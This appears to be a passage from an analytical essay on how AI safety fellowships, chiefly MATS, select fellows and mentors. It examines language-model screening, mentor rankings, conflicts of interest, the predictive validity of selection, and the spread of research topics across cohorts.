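Besides the people who got through on the composite, staff let in 133 because the language model had recommended them for particular streams, and 14 because they had scored in the top tenth on a coding test. At least one mentor also ran a separate process. Applicants could enter several tracks, so some with low empirical scores may have reached the streams through the theory or policy tracks.

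### How much the mentors still decide

The central review eliminated 1,399 of the 2,077 people who got no offer, about two-thirds. The staff who designed it therefore had a large influence on whom the mentors could consider, though the review could not give anyone a place.

The language model also gave advice on each pairing of an applicant with a stream, which the streams could ignore. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 pairings. The model favored advancing the applicant in 91% of them, and the streams ranked only 3% of those it favored. Because the model favored so many pairings, mentors still had to do nearly all the choosing.

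Mentors' rankings also differed from the central score. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the two for the 25 streams that ranked at least five people. A correlation of 1 would mean a stream ranked its applicants in exactly the order of their composite scores, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ran from −0.60 to 0.88, and seven were negative. Most of the 25 streams ranked ten people or fewer, so chance alone could produce a wide spread. Some evidence suggests that different groups of streams look for different skills. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, streams that study the internal workings of models favored mathematics, while streams on control and oversight leaned toward software engineering and soft skills.

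Applicants have some say too, since they rank the streams. Of the 108 people who had accepted an offer by the time of the analysis, 40 went to their first choice and 66 to one of their top three, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*.

MATS has kept this structure since then but changed the tests. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), a fellow accepted for autumn 2026 describes a coding test and a test of research judgment, each about an hour and a half, followed by essays for nine streams. Eight streams rejected the writer. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, interviewed the writer for 25 minutes and made an offer within days. For winter 2027, MATS added a 20-minute reasoning test to the general application and a coding assessment of three to five hours for the empirical track. Applicants in the other tracks went straight from the general application to choosing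 streams. At the end, a matching process uses both sides' rankings to give each successful applicant a single offer.

Mentors' influence continues after the fellowship starts. According to MATS, a fellow needs a strong project and the mentor's endorsement to get an extension. MATS accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for one.

### Other programs divide the choice differently

Much of what follows comes from the blogger who logged the time spent on seven applications, and procedures may have changed since late 2025.

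| Program | Who selects | When fellows get a mentor or project |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Central review narrows the pool, then streams rank | Before the offer |
| Astra | Central tests, plus interviews and work tests by streams | Before the offer |
| SPAR | Mentors, project by project | Before the offer |
| ERA | Interviewers acting for the whole program | After selection |
| LASR Labs | The program | After selection, once fellows have formed teams |

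SPAR gives mentors the most freedom. Applicants apply to individual projects and answer questions about each one, and SPAR tells them that mentors use their own criteria. The blogger applied to five projects and interviewed for two. SPAR then sent a rejection, which surprised both interviewing mentors. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and the blogger got a place after asking the organizers.

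ERA comes closer to having program staff choose the researchers. After a first application, candidates record video answers to questions, with 30 seconds to think and five minutes to speak. The last step is an hour-long interview, which in the blogger's case was with someone from IAPS, so even here the program relied on an outsider's judgment. Matching with mentors comes later, and in *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Winter 2026 Fellowship*, one of ERA's research managers describes it as part of the job. A commenter there who failed at the recorded interview said they weren't used to the format. Everyone at ERA has to get through the same interview, whereas a SPAR applicant who interviews badly with one mentor might still impress another.

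LASR Labs first selects participants, who then form teams. The program pairs each team with a mentor's project. This suits people who are flexible about their topic. The blogger thought it risky for anyone with a definite research plan, because applicants accept a place before they know whether any of the projects will interest them.

The Anthropic Fellows Program has the fewest layers between funder and researcher, because Anthropic pays, selects and supervises the fellows itself. Anthropic says it cares more about the ability to carry out research than about credentials, and that more than 35% of past fellows went on to join the company full-time. Choosing a fellow is therefore partly choosing a possible employee, which may make reviewers more careful but also gives them a reason to prefer people who would be useful at Anthropic over those who would be more useful elsewhere.

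### When several programs use the same filter

An applicant rejected by one program can try another, which gives some protection against bad luck. That protection is weaker when the programs rely on the same evidence, as MATS and Astra did in late 2025 when they shared a coding test and references.

Suppose 100 good researchers apply to two programs, and a coding test wrongly fails one in five of them. If each program sets its own test and the errors are independent, each test fails 20 people, and only four people fail both. If the programs share a test, each program still fails 20 people, but they are the same 20, so 20 good researchers miss out on both programs because of a single test.

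The real effect is surely smaller, since neither program relied on the test alone. The blogger had a perfect coding score and got an offer from Astra but not from MATS. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes the opposite result in 2026. Astra and OpenAI's fellowship both rejected the applicant, while MATS accepted them despite a score of 435 out of 600 on MATS's coding test, which seemed to be near the bottom of the range. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they show that a program's later steps can outweigh a test score and that MATS and Astra can reach different decisions about the same person.

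Sharing references probably adds less to the problem than sharing a test does, because most applicants would name the same two people everywhere anyway, and a lukewarm referee would give each program a lukewarm reference. Whom an applicant knows matters more. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of the summer 2026 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those who did not. Some of that gap must reflect real experience, because people who have worked at a safety organization have usually done some safety research. About three-quarters of the ranked applicants had no such referee, but if every program favors these references, the same newcomers will be at a disadvantage everywhere.

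Programs also use each other's decisions as evidence. MATS recommends programs such as SPAR to people who want to strengthen their applications. An early acceptance therefore makes later ones more likely, so even an unlucky early rejection lowers an applicant's chances at other programs.

Two proposals would link the programs more closely. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* suggests that fellowships write letters of recommendation for strong candidates they turn down, so that other programs can spend less time reviewing them. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) discusses a shared database that would record what kind of rejection each applicant received, and reports that someone is already building one. The database would also save reviewers' time, but the letters seem safer because they only pass on favorable assessments. A database that labeled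 people as long shots could spread one program's mistake to all of them, and the applicant might never find out.

### Conflicts of interest

AI safety is a small field, and the people best able to judge a mentor are often that mentor's colleagues, collaborators or rivals. Several advisors were applying to be mentors themselves. MATS required advisors to flag conflicts of interest and, for example, ignored the scores they gave themselves. These measures deal with the most obvious conflicts, but they do less about advisors who sincerely think their own line of research is the most important and score everyone accordingly, which is probably more common. MATS created the extra places for people whose scores averaged between 5 and 7 partly in response to this problem.

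At first MATS kept the advisors' names private because it thought they would rate more honestly if nobody could pressure them, as in anonymous peer review. A commenter objected that totals by research area were not enough for anyone to audit a chain of trust, and asked for names. MATS later published 10 of the 12 names, and the other two advisors asked not to be listed. Outsiders can now check the panel for obvious gaps or alliances, but they cannot see how anyone voted.

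Many mentors work at AI companies that hire MATS alumni, so a stream can serve as a long trial period for a future employee at a charity's expense. MATS tells applicants that it has "no financial stake in the AI industry". That may be true of the charity, apart from modest gifts of computing from AI companies, but some of the mentors who rank applicants do have one. This conflict of interest is hard to avoid, because a program that barred company researchers would lose some of the best supervisors in the field.

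The main funder's staff can also serve as mentors in the programs it funds. MATS's mentor directory has a page for Jake Mendel, a program officer in technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving. This does not mean that he takes part in decisions about grants to MATS. Still, it may be awkward for a program to turn down a prospective mentor who works for its largest donor, or for a funder to criticize a program in which its staff have taught. MATS publishes a conflict of interest policy and a whistleblower policy, and anyone with a serious concern can write to its board through a form whose submissions only the board can read.

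### What rejected applicants can find out

Applicants have less power than anyone else in the process, and what they learn from a rejection varies a lot. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares letters from about 20 organizations. A few sent only a short, generic note. MATS was among the best, with different letters for applicants rejected at different stages. One person who reached the mentors' stage got long comments on their work test and a list of resources suited to their project, though a language model had written much of this feedback.

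A commenter on the post with experience in high-volume recruitment warned that detailed feedback carries legal risk in some countries because it might reveal unlawful discrimination. This gives organizations a reason to say little, but applicants who were treated unfairly would then have no way to know, which is an argument for giving more feedback.

Feedback does not give applicants a way to appeal, and the usual remedy for a bad decision at MATS is to apply again. European and British data protection law may give some applicants further rights. MATS's *Privacy policy* (2026) lists scores, rankings and assessors' comments among the personal information that MATS holds, and people covered by those laws can ask for a copy of theirs. The policy also states that MATS makes no "solely automated decisions" with legal or similarly significant effects. In the published outline of the summer 2026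 process, a language model does the screening and grading, and there is no step in which a person confirms each rejection. Staff may have confirmed rejections anyway, or MATS may not consider losing a funded place a significant enough effect. An applicant rejected because of the score would have good reason to ask MATS which explanation is correct.

### What the funder can see or veto

A funder that makes individual grants can turn down a particular person. In MATS's published procedures, the funder has no such step.

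The funder has influence mostly before and after a cohort, when it can look at the public list of mentors and at what past fellows have done. Grantmakers from AI safety funders sat on the advisory panel for winter 2024-25, so they had some say over mentors, though they were only a few of the 12 advisors. During the argument over anonymity, someone replying for MATS compared the program and its primary funders to journal editors, on whom the integrity of peer review depends. An editor can normally see the reviews and overrule them, but MATS's published procedures don't let funders do either.

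Funders might not want the power to veto fellows. To use it well, they would have to learn enough about each fellow, and bundling exists to spare them that work. A veto would also bring back their preference for people they already know, one of the complaints about hurried individual grants. Mentors have such preferences too, but there are about 100 mentors, and they don't all know the same people.

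A funder could check the selection process without taking it over. It might read the files of 20 people who got offers and 20 who were turned down at different stages, to see whether the reasons for each decision were sound. At an hour each, that would take 40 hours per cohort, less than 1% of the 6,500 hours that bundling saved in the earlier worked example. The obstacle is access to the files, because MATS's privacy policy allows it to share data with mentors, assessors and prospective employers, among others, but does not list funders. MATS would have to ask applicants for permission, remove their names, or bring in the funder's reviewer as one of its assessors.

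## How well does program selection pick researchers?

The most detailed evidence comes from MATS's analysis of fellow selection (May 2026), which links people's applications to what happened to them afterwards. MATS can easily check whether its composite score agrees with mentors' choices, because it has both for every applicant. Checking whether the mentors chose well is much harder, because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted and can't tell how the others would have done.

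### Does the score find the people mentors want?

MATS measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separated the two groups would give 1.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for predicting which of the 1,683 applicants to the summer 2026 empirical track were ranked by a stream. That figure is partly circular, because the score largely determined who reached the streams, and streams could rank only those applicants. Among the 791 who reached the streams, the AUC was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.72). So if a stream ranked one of these applicants and no stream ranked another, the first would have the higher composite score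 about two times in three.

Changing the weights in the composite score makes little difference. In MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, weights fitted to the streams' rankings raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71. The real gain is probably smaller, because MATS tested the new weights on the same people it used to fit them. Weighting all five skills equally did exactly as well as the weights MATS had chosen by judgment. The fitted formula gave no weight to machine-learning engineering, which makes up 17.5% of MATS's composite.

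A test of research judgment looks more promising. About half of the finalists took it, evaluating a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that the test predicted rankings about as well as the composite did for the same people (0.63 against 0.62). The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so each seems to measure something that the other doesn't. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the test to the composite raised the AUC by about 0.05, though the confidence interval just included zero. Streams did not simply follow the test score. They ranked only three of the 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools, although those 24 scored as high on average as the top group.

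### Do the chosen fellows do well?

Mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the program's mission. MATS averages these ratings into a score out of 10. The table below combines results from MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. CodeSignal is a commercial coding test.

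| | Sixth cohort | Seventh | Eighth | Ninth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean mentor rating | 7.20 | 7.34 | 7.16 | 7.52 |
| Fellows rated 8 or higher | 22% | 33% | 25% | 40% |
| CodeSignal and admission (AUC) | – | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| CodeSignal and mentor rating (correlation) | – | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Variation in ratings explained by the application (R-squared) | – | 8% | 34% | 26% |

The coding test predicted who got in, but among those who got in, scores had almost no relationship with the ratings. MATS calls this the CodeSignal paradox and recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight, but the program has kept a coding test.

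The last row covers everything in the application that MATS could turn into a number. For all three cohorts, this included the coding score, education and a count of skills at different levels of expertise. For the eighth and ninth, it also included reviewers' grades for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. R-squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a formula accounts for. At 0%, the formula is no more accurate than predicting the average rating for everyone, and at 100% it predicts every rating exactly.

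These percentages probably overstate how informative the applications are. A formula with several inputs will fit some of the random variation in any small group, and each of these groups had only 55 to 67 fellows. If MATS used five inputs for the seventh cohort and nine for the other two, as its description suggests, random inputs would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation on average. The standard correction for this leaves nothing for the seventh cohort, about 24% for the eighth and 12% for the ninth. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists smaller groups for two of the cohorts, which would lower the corrected figures slightly.

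Human reviewers may do better than simple automated counts. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four grades from human reviewers explained 16% of the variation in fellows' ratings for the eighth cohort and 18% for the ninth. A language model's counts of each applicant's skills explained 5% and 6%, little more than expected by chance. MATS notes that this comparison is unfair to the 2026 process, because nobody regraded the old applications with the full rubric. MATS had not yet tested the full rubric directly against performance, because the summer 2026 fellows did not have ratings.

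### Why a useful test can look useless

The coding test may have performed poorly for a reason unrelated to its quality. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program that admits anyone who passes a coding test or has a strong research record.

| Applicants | Number | Would do well | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test only | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| Strong record only | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| Both | 10 | 7 | Yes |
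| Neither | 790 | 79 | No |

In the whole pool, 43% of people who passed the test would do well, compared with 13% of those who failed, so the test is clearly useful. But the program only has results for the 210 people it admitted. Among them, 43% of those who passed do well, compared with 40% of those who failed, because everyone admitted without passing had a strong record to make up for it.

A program that looked only at its own fellows might conclude that the test was worthless and drop it. The program would then admit the 110 people with strong records and fill the other 100 places more or less at random, and about 60 of its fellows would do well instead of 87.

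Statisticians call this problem range restriction. It almost certainly affects MATS, where only 72 of the 894 people with a coding score passed the mentors' bar for the eighth cohort. The fellows also show a trade-off like the one in the example. In all three cohorts, those with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for mission alignment, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Mentors may have accepted weaker coders who were unusually committed.

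The near-zero correlation is a good reason not to use the coding score to choose between two applicants who are both strong enough to get in, but it does not show that MATS could drop the test without admitting worse fellows. To find that out, MATS would have to admit some applicants regardless of their scores.

The same problem limits the one comparison with an outside test. Anthropic and OpenAI run a stream at MATS that gives applicants a five-hour research-engineering task, designed independently of the composite. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of just 0.05 between composite and task scores among 87 people. All 87 had already passed several selection stages, so their composite scores were similar. With so few people, the true correlation in that group could be from −0.17 to 0.26.

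Medicine has a similar puzzle. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, compared application data from five emergency medicine residency programs with later assessments of the doctors they admitted. The selection factors did not correlate with performance, though this study, too, covered only people who had already been selected.

### How far to trust the mentors' ratings

The ratings themselves may also be part of the problem. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, depending on the cohort, compared with about 25% if the ratings were unrelated. That corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings.

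MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences every specific judgment about them. Some of the overlap could be real, since fellows with more domain skill should also be better at carrying out research. There is less reason to expect skill at running experiments to go along with commitment to the mission, yet both ratings follow the general impression about equally.

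Mentors also have a stake in the ratings because they picked and supervised these fellows, so a low rating reflects partly on them. Each mentor has their own idea of what a 7 means, which adds noise that no application could predict. If half the variation in ratings were noise, even a perfect application process would explain only the other half.

The other available measures don't match the mentors' ratings. MATS also has reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the program. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these grades had correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, and almost no correlation with whether the fellow later published.

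Applications seem to predict publication somewhat better. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but one of the four cohorts had only 21 people, and MATS again tested its formulas on the same people it used to fit them. The clearest single predictor in the two most recent cohorts was the grade for publication record, so people who had published before tended to publish again. That grade helps least with the beginners whom a training program is supposed to find.

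### What a reference from inside the field is worth

In summer 2026, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those who did not. This gap overstates the advantage of having such a referee, because the second group includes 412 people with no references on file, of whom streams ranked only three. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* notes that applicants who drop out early often never submit references. Without those 412 people, the 7.2% rises to 8.9%. Among finalists in the empirical track, having a referee at an AI safety organization gave an AUC of only 0.57, though it was still the strongest signal of any referee type.

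MATS has compared referees with later performance only for the ninth cohort. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 to the 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organization and 7.31 to the 54 without one. A gap that small could easily be chance. Once MATS accounted for the reviewers' grades, knowing about the referee did not help predict mentors' ratings. Fellows with a referee from academic AI or machine learning were rated lower than those without one (7.18 against 7.67), even though streams were more likely to rank applicants with such referees the following summer.

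Fellows who knew the right referee were rated slightly higher than outsiders, which is weak evidence against pure favoritism. If mentors had admitted them only for their connections, they should have done worse than outsiders, who would have had to meet a higher standard. The evidence would be stronger if the ratings came from outside the field, because mentors who favor familiar people when choosing fellows may also favor them when rating them.

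A safety referee's reference can be informative but unfair, since an equally able applicant who lives far from any safety organization may have no way to get one. MATS recommends showing reviewers more prominently which applicants have a safety referee, but data from the ninth cohort give this little support. If the reviewers' grades already contain the useful information, the label mostly gives mentors another chance to favor people close to their own circle.

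### Better researchers, or more demand for machine-learning skill?

In late 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in a discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka strongly disagreed. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, and used to help manage the Long-Term Future Fund. He thought it obvious that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and said half of the participants could not really explain at the end of the program why AI might threaten human survival. He wrote that they might be better machine-learning researchers but were worse contributors to the field.

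Kidd replied that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had risen consistently. He rejected the claim about half the participants. He thought Habryka was noticing a shift from theoretical to empirical research.

Habryka did not accept the lower acceptance rate as evidence of quality. He worried that a prestigious program attracts people who want the prestige and learn to look like good candidates, and such a program would also reject more applicants every year. He took the mentor ratings more seriously, but guessed that they were rising because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill and MATS had become good at supplying it. He asked whether Kidd had ratings over time for each mentor.

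Kidd said this reading was basically correct. More and more mentors cared mainly about carrying out research, which he considered "a feature, not a bug". He said most of the technical mentors Habryka admired also cared mostly about research ability and thought people could learn strategy on the job. Habryka partly agreed about learning on the job, but he was pessimistic about recruiting people who did not seem to care much about the danger. He also thought mentors who do good research don't necessarily know what matters most for the field. Another mentor in the thread doubted that concern about the danger was the right thing to look for and preferred people who badly want to understand how intelligence works, but had not seen many of them at MATS either.

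By the end, the two mostly agreed about what the ratings measure but disagreed about whether mentors want the right things, which mentors' ratings can't settle. The 2026 applications offer some support for Habryka's description of the mentors. Given an applicant's composite score, the number of AI safety activities on their application did not help predict whether a stream would rank them, and a score for how they prioritized different AI risks helped slightly, if at all.

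Both men also assumed that ratings were rising. Kidd had no plots ready at the time, and the averages MATS later published show little sign of a rise over the cohorts then complete. The sixth, seventh and eighth cohorts averaged 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16. Ratings may have risen before the sixth cohort, and they did rise in the ninth, the first with a partial central review, when the share of fellows rated 8 or higher reached 40%. MATS sees no clear jump in quality there, but the increase is larger than chance would usually produce. Separate averages for research execution and knowledge of AI safety would be a better test of Habryka's complaint, because a gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

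Kidd offered to bet that MATS participants had much more research impact on average than those at SPAR, which had accepted about three times as many people. In response, Habryka readily agreed that accepting everyone would be worse than selecting participants as MATS did.

### Do grantmakers choose better?

No study has had a program and a grantmaker judge the same applicants and then followed all of them, so the two can't be compared directly. The nearest check on individual grants is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, in which Sempere (2021) looked up what had become of 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them. He judged six more successful than expected, five as successful as expected, three disappointing and three unsuccessful, and found too little information to judge the other six.

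That makes 11 successes out of 23, or 11 out of 17 if the unknown cases are excluded. Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money that went to successful grants. He worked alone from quick searches of public information, and when he followed up on some grants, he learned that projects with no visible output had sometimes produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Some of the grants were not for research, including one that paid for videos about AI alignment and another for a community center in Moscow. Like MATS, Sempere had no information about rejected applicants. He noticed that grantees did better when they had already done the kind of work they were seeking funding for, much as past publications predicted later ones at MATS.

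Few people have repeated the exercise. *Review of past grants*, a later forum post, complained that EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, published reports on the grants it made but not on how they turned out.

Open Philanthropy has also tested its grantmakers' foresight with forecasts. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) describes how its investigators attach forecasts to their grant recommendations and later check them. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. According to slides from Open Philanthropy, the investigators scored 0.217, while forecasting the overall base rate every time would have scored 0.250. Their probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of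 the time. But their score was only about 13% lower than the base-rate score.

That 13% can be read like an R-squared, and it falls within the range of corrected figures for MATS's applications, zero to about 24%. The comparison doesn't mean much, because the forecasts covered grants in many fields and often concerned specific milestones. Open Philanthropy also cautions that forecasters typically scored their own forecasts, and that the scored forecasts may not represent the rest.

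Another way to judge selectors is to see whether they agree with each other. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers from MATS and Constellation to score 135 research proposals, with four researchers reading each one. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. After discussion, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68% for judgments made with strong confidence, but was 49% across all judgments. Agreement reached 77% on a final set of clear-cut comparisons.

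Baig and colleagues also tested language models on the clear-cut set. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance. MATS uses a language model to grade people's experience, which is probably easier than judging research ideas, but these results are a reason to keep people in charge of judging proposals.

The same language model wrote all 135 proposals, so they probably differed less than real applications do. Mentors and grantmakers also look at an applicant's past work, which gives them more to agree on. They should find it easier to reject a clearly weak applicant than to choose between two good ones. Another mentor or grantmaker might well have chosen differently among applicants close to the cutoff.

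## Does bundling narrow the range of research that gets done?

A program could choose excellent researchers and still put too many of them on the same few problems. Individual grants carry that risk too, because applicants and grantmakers also follow fashions. Testing whether bundling narrows research would require comparing the topics in a cohort with the topics the same money would have supported through individual grants. No one seems to have made that comparison, but MATS has published enough to show how its mix of topics has changed and what may have changed it.

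### How a program could narrow research

Fellows mostly work on problems that interest their mentors. In winter 2023-24, according to Rocket and colleagues, mentors most often shaped their scholars' research, and some assigned topics or offered a list to choose from. Sixty fellows who might each have had their own idea could end up extending about ten existing agendas.

The real loss is probably smaller, because many of them would not have pursued their own ideas anyway. When MATS asked that cohort what they would have done without the program, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, so perhaps a quarter gave up a chance to follow their own agenda. People could give several answers, and the others included a job at a tech company outside the field (21%), alignment research with a mentor (13%) and classes (13%).

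A program can also let fellows choose their projects. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) describes fellows doing a governance project "of their choice". The corresponding sentence in GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) reads "under expert guidance" instead, though that may only be a change of wording.

Research could narrow further if most mentors came from a few employers. Figures in the comments on the winter 2023-24 retrospective imply that roughly a third of scholars had mentors at the companies building the most advanced models. Mentors rated 85% of scholars at 6 out of 10 or higher for commitment to reducing AI risk, and 27% of those scholars had a mentor at such a company, compared with 63% of scholars with lower ratings.

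Mentors who work together may change direction together. At MATS's summer 2025 symposium, six of the eleven posters on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, had Neel Nanda or Arthur Conmy as a mentor. Both are on the same team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Conmy, Smith and colleagues explain that over the previous year their team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that bear more directly on safety. They may well be right, but when one team changes its mind, it can redirect about half of a cohort's interpretability projects.

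Fellows may also pick topics that lead to jobs. In winter 2023-24, before a career fair, 23 scholars told MATS which organizations they wanted to meet, and the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter suspected people wanted to work at these companies because of their research, and chose that research because they wanted to work there. Someone replying for MATS pointed out most of the cohort worked on subjects in which the companies had world-leading teams. Nanda also found the preferences reasonable, though he said that working at Google DeepMind obviously biased him.

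The survey isn't enough to settle this, because it was small and respondents said who should come to the fair, not where they hoped to work. Another commenter thought MATS's applicants already leaned toward company research, partly because funders had favored work that companies can do. If so, individual grants would also lean toward that kind of work.

The relevance rule in MATS's scoring for summer 2026 discouraged changes of field more directly. An outstanding physicist or economist with the top research grade of 4 could lose 0.8 points from their composite score because of the 0.60 multiplier for a distant field. That is more than the 0.68-point difference between the average scores of applicants who reached the streams and those who failed the central review.

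MATS had some reason for the rule, since people who already know a subject can get more done in twelve weeks. But it applied the same discount to every stream, and streams seem to value research experience differently. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how much each part of an application affected the chance that a stream would rank the applicant. The coefficient for research skills, adjusted for relevance, was 0.81 for interpretability streams, 0.25 for control and oversight, and 0.10 for tests of dangerous capabilities. These estimates are rough, since each group of streams ranked only 41 to 60 people. They also combine skill with relevance, so they don't show how a stream would treat a very skilled researcher from outside the field.

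Applicants could avoid the discount by choosing streams close to their earlier work, which would help them get in but also keep them in areas they already knew. MATS could find out how many people the rule kept out by rescoring the old applications without it.

### How a program could widen research

Grantmakers working separately can each make a sensible choice and still produce a lopsided result. Suppose five grantmakers can each fund two researchers, and all five think the best split of the ten grants is six for interpretability and four for control. If the two strongest proposals each grantmaker receives are about interpretability, and each funds those two, all ten grants go to interpretability. A program that fills all ten places together can choose six interpretability researchers and four control researchers.

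Rocket and colleagues describe MATS's aim as a "diverse portfolio of research bets", in which the value of adding one mentor depends on who the others are. When choosing mentors, MATS asked whether an unusual agenda might lead to a new way of thinking about the problem, and whether a prospective mentor could already find students through a university. It also worried about accidentally steering the whole field. At the time, a cohort had about 60 scholars, and MATS estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers.

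*MATS mentor selection* shows how the mix of research areas changed between application and enrollment for winter 2024-25. Oversight means supervising AI systems, including on tasks that people can't easily check. Evaluations are tests of what models can do or tend to do. Agency covers the theory of agents and how they cooperate.

| Track | Mentor applicants | Accepted mentors | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
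|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21% | 29% | 31% | 2.2 |
| Interpretability | 28% | 18% | 23% | 2.6 |
| Evaluations | 16% | 21% | 22% | 2.1 |
| Agency | 17% | 16% | 13% | 1.7 |
| Governance | 17% | 16% | 10% | 1.3 |

Interpretability was the most common field among MATS mentor applicants. MATS accepted 7 of the 24 interpretability applicants, compared with 11 of the 18 in oversight and control. Interpretability therefore fell from 28% of applicants to 18% of accepted mentors, but those mentors took more scholars each, so the field ended up with 23% of scholars. Governance had a smaller share of scholars than of mentors because its mentors averaged only 1.3 scholars each. A program that wants a balanced cohort has to consider how many scholars each mentor takes as well as which mentors it accepts.

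A program also needs mentors to choose from. For summer 2023, MATS approached seven researchers in governance and strategy, and only one was interested. It later approached 25 and heard from seven more. A commenter on the winter 2023-24 retrospective wanted MATS to move much closer to ERA's mix of research, with two-thirds of ERA's fellows going to work on governance or technical governance. MATS replied that ERA and the policy fellowships already had much of the available talent. If so, MATS could add governance places mainly by taking mentors from those programs, and the total amount of governance research might hardly change.

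Specialized programs can therefore make the field more varied than any one cohort. MATS included very little governance research in early 2024, but a funder that also paid for ERA would have seen a good deal of it.

A program's choices also depend partly on its funders. MATS acknowledged in 2023 that its funders' preferences partly determined which mentors it supported, and it wanted a wider range of funders so that it could back more speculative research. A large funder could also look for gaps itself by reviewing all its individual grants together, so bundling helps most when the funder's staff don't have time to do that.

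### What MATS fellows have worked on

Simply counting topics would give a topic with one fellow the same weight as a topic with fifty. The effective number of topics takes their sizes into account:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If four topics have shares of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% of a cohort, the squares add up to 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.34. The effective number of topics is 1 / 0.34, or about 2.9, compared with 4 if the shares were equal. The cohort is as concentrated as one divided equally among roughly three topics.

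The table below applies the measure to four MATS cohorts. The figures are shares of scholars for the first two cohorts and, for the other two, shares of the symposium posters that MATS (2025) and MATS (2026) sorted by track. Security posters are excluded so that the categories match.

| | Winter 2023-24 | Winter 2024-25 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 23% | 17% | 34% |
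| Oversight and control | 17% | 31% | 33% | 26% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 22% | 22% | 12% |
| Agency | 8% | 13% | 14% | 12% |
| Governance | – | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| Other or not stated | 13% | – | – | – |
| Effective number of topics | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The 13% in the first column is 3% formal verification (proving mathematically that a system has some property) and 10% that MATS did not break down. The effective number counts that 10% as one topic.

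MATS thought that interpretability took up too much of the winter 2023-24 cohort. Interpretability came up in 52% of the symposium talks and filled the first day. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network, came up in 37%. Rocket and colleagues planned to reduce interpretability's share and add evaluations, oversight, control and governance. MATS had at least four governance mentors among the 40 in summer 2024, and by the following winter interpretability had fallen to 23%.

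The shift did not last, and by winter 2026 interpretability was again the largest category, with 17 of the 54 posters, counting the four on security. The original plan was mainly about mechanistic interpretability, but many of the 2026 projects sound different. Several tested whether people can trust a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Governance has grown more steadily, from almost nothing to about one poster in six.

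The last three effective numbers are too close together to show a trend. Moving three of the winter 2026 posters from interpretability to evaluations would raise that cohort's figure from 4.2 to 4.6. None of the three is far from an even spread. If 77 people picked at random among five equally popular topics, the effective number would be about 4.8 rather than 5, and the winter 2024-25 figure was 4.4.

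MATS now has more mentors per participant than it used to, which suggests more variety in the research. In summer 2023 it had one mentor for every four scholars. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives 57 mentors for 98 fellows, and by summer 2026 there were five mentors for every six fellows. Some mentors share a stream and an agenda, so the number of agendas has probably grown more slowly than the number of mentors.

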